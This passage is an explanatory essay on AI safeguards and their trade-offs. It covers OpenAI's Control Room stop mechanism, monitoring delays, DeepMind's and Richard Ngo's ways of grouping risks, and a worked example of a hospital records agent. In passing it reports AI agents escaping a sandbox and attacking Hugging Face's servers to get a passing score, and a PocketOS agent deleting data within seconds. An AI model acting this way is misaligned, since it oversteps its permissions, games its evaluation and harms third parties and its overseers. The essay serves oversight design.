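OpenAI has built Control Room, an automatic stop for its research. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the software running a model must get permission from Control Room before producing each answer. Once a person or an automated monitor decides to stop a task, the model halts within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all requests stop until it is working again.

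Those 35 seconds are a small part of the response time. In September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. If detection took the full 15 minutes and the reviewer decided instantly, the stop would account for about 3% of the total, so faster detection would help far more than a faster stop. An agent taking one action per second could take more than 1,100 actions during the whole response.

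Even so, a response within minutes can be quick enough. In OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident, its new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, which would have left more than a day to stop them. The same monitors would have been too slow to stop the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

Monitoring also costs money. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored models use.

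### Grouping risks by remedy

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind group risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because that affects which safeguards work. If the user is the adversary, the developer should block that user's access to dangerous capabilities. If the AI system is the adversary, the developer should improve its training, limit its access and monitor it closely, as it would an untrusted insider.

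Honest mistakes involve no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering can address much of the risk. Shah and colleagues suggest making the system more capable, keeping it away from extremely high stakes, introducing it in stages and adding "shields" that check whether an action is safe. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a single developer can't provide.

Developers can use this grouping as a starting point. If a case involves both misuse and misalignment, Shah and colleagues would combine the safeguards for each.

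Richard Ngo thinks the distinction between misuse and misalignment is not worth drawing. He argues in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024) that once AI systems are agents, a person misuses one by telling it to do something harmful on its own, and its behaviour from then on looks much like that of an agent that chose the same goal without being told.

Ngo points out that human misuse and AI misbehaviour also raise many of the same technical problems. Developers want to monitor both users and AI systems. They want to find hidden triggers that make a model behave badly, whether a person planted them or they arose in training. They also want to stop messages that push a model into harmful behaviour, whether from a person or another AI system.

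Ngo proposes thinking about a "misaligned coalition", a group of people and AI systems trying to gain power illegitimately. People or AI systems might lead it, or nobody might know who is in charge. Ngo thinks that who leads it usually makes no difference to the work of stopping it.

Monitoring what agents do supports his argument. A monitor that detects an agent breaking into a stranger's server can raise the alarm whether or not anyone ordered the attack. Monitoring could have caught both the spies who used Claude Code and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Google DeepMind lists it among its safeguards for both misuse and misalignment.

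The safeguards overlap less once an attack has been detected. If a customer ordered the attack, the developer can close that customer's account and leave the model available to everyone else. If the model attacked on its own, closing one account achieves little, because every other customer uses the same model. The developer may have to restrict the model for everyone and change its training.

Customer checks don't address the danger Ngo describes, since they work only against misuse. Even a perfect check on everyone using OpenAI's models would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI itself was running the test and its staff didn't intend to attack anyone.

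So Ngo is mostly right about detecting and containing an attack in progress, but not about preventing one, because prevention depends heavily on where the harmful goal came from. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly says that misalignment, human misuse and organisational failure need not have the same causes or safeguards.

His coalition also leaves out harms that involve no attempt to gain power. The PocketOS agent was trying to fix a login problem, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score.

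Ngo's other distinction, between small and large actors, is more useful because a safeguard suited to one kind of misuse can be wrong for another. Someone worried about terrorists making biological weapons may want to keep powerful models out of public hands. But a state that makes such weapons will have the models anyway, so Ngo suggests that releasing them publicly could help everyone else defend themselves.

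### Where safeguards conflict

A safeguard against one source of danger can make another worse, as the table shows.

| Safeguard | What it helps with | What it can make worse | A partial solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A more capable model | Honest mistakes | The harm that misuse can do | Narrow permissions and filters on dangerous requests |
| Human approval of each action | Errors and unwanted actions | Slow responses by defenders | Approval only for actions that are hard to undo |
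| Restricted access | Misuse by criminals | Concentration of power | Access for courts, legislatures and independent researchers |
| Monitoring | Misuse and misalignment | Loss of privacy | Limits on who can read the records, and for how long |
| An automatic stop | Fast, repeated errors | Dependence on a system that can suddenly stop | A manual way to continue the work |

Some invented numbers show how to weigh the first conflict. Suppose a better model cuts mistakes from 1,000 a year to 100. Criminals make ten serious attempts to misuse it each year, and the better model raises each attempt's chance of success from 5% to 20%. Switching to the better model prevents 900 mistakes a year and adds an average of 1.5 successful attacks. The switch is worthwhile only if a successful attack does less than 600 times as much harm as a mistake.

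That comparison will differ between models and uses. A better scheduling assistant prevents mistakes and offers criminals very little, while a better virology assistant could help someone do a lot of harm in one successful attack.

The conflict over human approval is easier to resolve, because people can approve some actions and not others. Approval is worth having if

(chance of an error) × (share of errors the reviewer catches) × (harm per error) > (cost of waiting and reviewing).

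Suppose a security agent wants to disconnect a computer that it thinks an intruder controls. It is wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer would catch 80% of those errors, and each error costs $500 in lost work. Requiring approval then saves an average of $8 per request. If an intruder could do $1,000 of damage during a ten-minute wait for approval, the agent should act first and let a person reconnect the computer later.

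If the agent instead wants to delete a database worth $5 million and is wrong once in a thousand times, the same reviewer saves $4,000 on average. Few deletions are so urgent that waiting would cost that much. The formula works less well if the reviewer is tired or hurried, because the share of errors they catch can fall close to zero.

The hardest conflict to resolve is over restricting access, because withholding a model creates the exclusive access that could help with a coup. Google DeepMind thinks ordinary background checks and access controls are enough against insiders at its current misuse thresholds, whereas Anthropic wants controls on chief executives once AI can greatly accelerate research. Anthropic's concern is more convincing for a company that withholds its strongest model, since insiders may then be the only people able to misuse it.

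Using different safeguards at different stages can ease some of these conflicts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes relying more on sealed environments and monitoring during training, when the company knows least about a model's propensities. As the model gets more access, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. It also keeps its most advanced models off the live internet while they train. That restriction would be impractical for many customers, whose agents need the internet to do their work.

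### A hospital's choice

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to update the appointments, medicines and allergies in patient records from doctors' notes. The agent would make about 300 changes an hour, a number invented for this example.

An agent that isn't capable enough could record 50 milligrams of a medicine instead of five. The hospital should put a shield between the agent and the records, a simple program that rejects any dose outside the usual range and any change where the patient's name and number don't match. The hospital should also test the agent on copies of old records and let it handle only appointments at first. A more capable model would make fewer mistakes, but the hospital should keep the shield because even a good model will sometimes get a dose wrong.

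The operators include the hospital's computer staff, who might give the agent access to everything because that is easier to set up. An employee could also use it to look up a neighbour, or a criminal could steal a login. The best safeguard against danger from operators is to limit the agent's permissions. The agent should be able to see only the records of patients whom the employee using it is treating, and should never be able to delete a record.

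Narrow permissions also help if the agent itself goes beyond its task. An alert for repeated attempts to open blocked records would cover both cases, as Ngo would expect. The hospital would still need to find out whether to discipline an employee or switch off the agent.

A doctor, nurse or pharmacist should approve changes to medicines and allergies, because a mistake there could kill someone. At 30 seconds each, approving all 300 changes made each hour would take two and a half hours, and the reviewers would probably stop reading carefully. If only 30 of the changes affect treatment, approving those takes 15 minutes. In an emergency, staff should be able to edit the record without waiting for the agent.

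Running speed matters if the agent starts repeating an error. It normally makes five changes a minute, so the hospital could cap it at ten. If staff took 30 minutes to notice a fault, the capped agent could damage at most 300 records. Without the cap, an agent making 20 changes a second could damage 36,000. The hospital could also stop the agent automatically when the shield rejects several changes in a row, as long as staff can still open and edit the records.

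If the hospital's agent only moved appointments, it would probably not count as high-risk under the AI Act. If it also decided which emergency patients to treat first, the Act's duties on deployers would apply to the hospital from December 2027. If the hospital used Claude to recommend treatments, Anthropic's rule about human review would already apply.

If the hospital could afford only one safeguard, the best choice would probably be a full history of every record, stored where the agent can't change it. Staff could then reverse a wrong change whether it came from a weak model, a fast one or a careless employee. But they couldn't reverse a dose that a nurse had already given, so without approvals the hospital should not let the agent change medicines.
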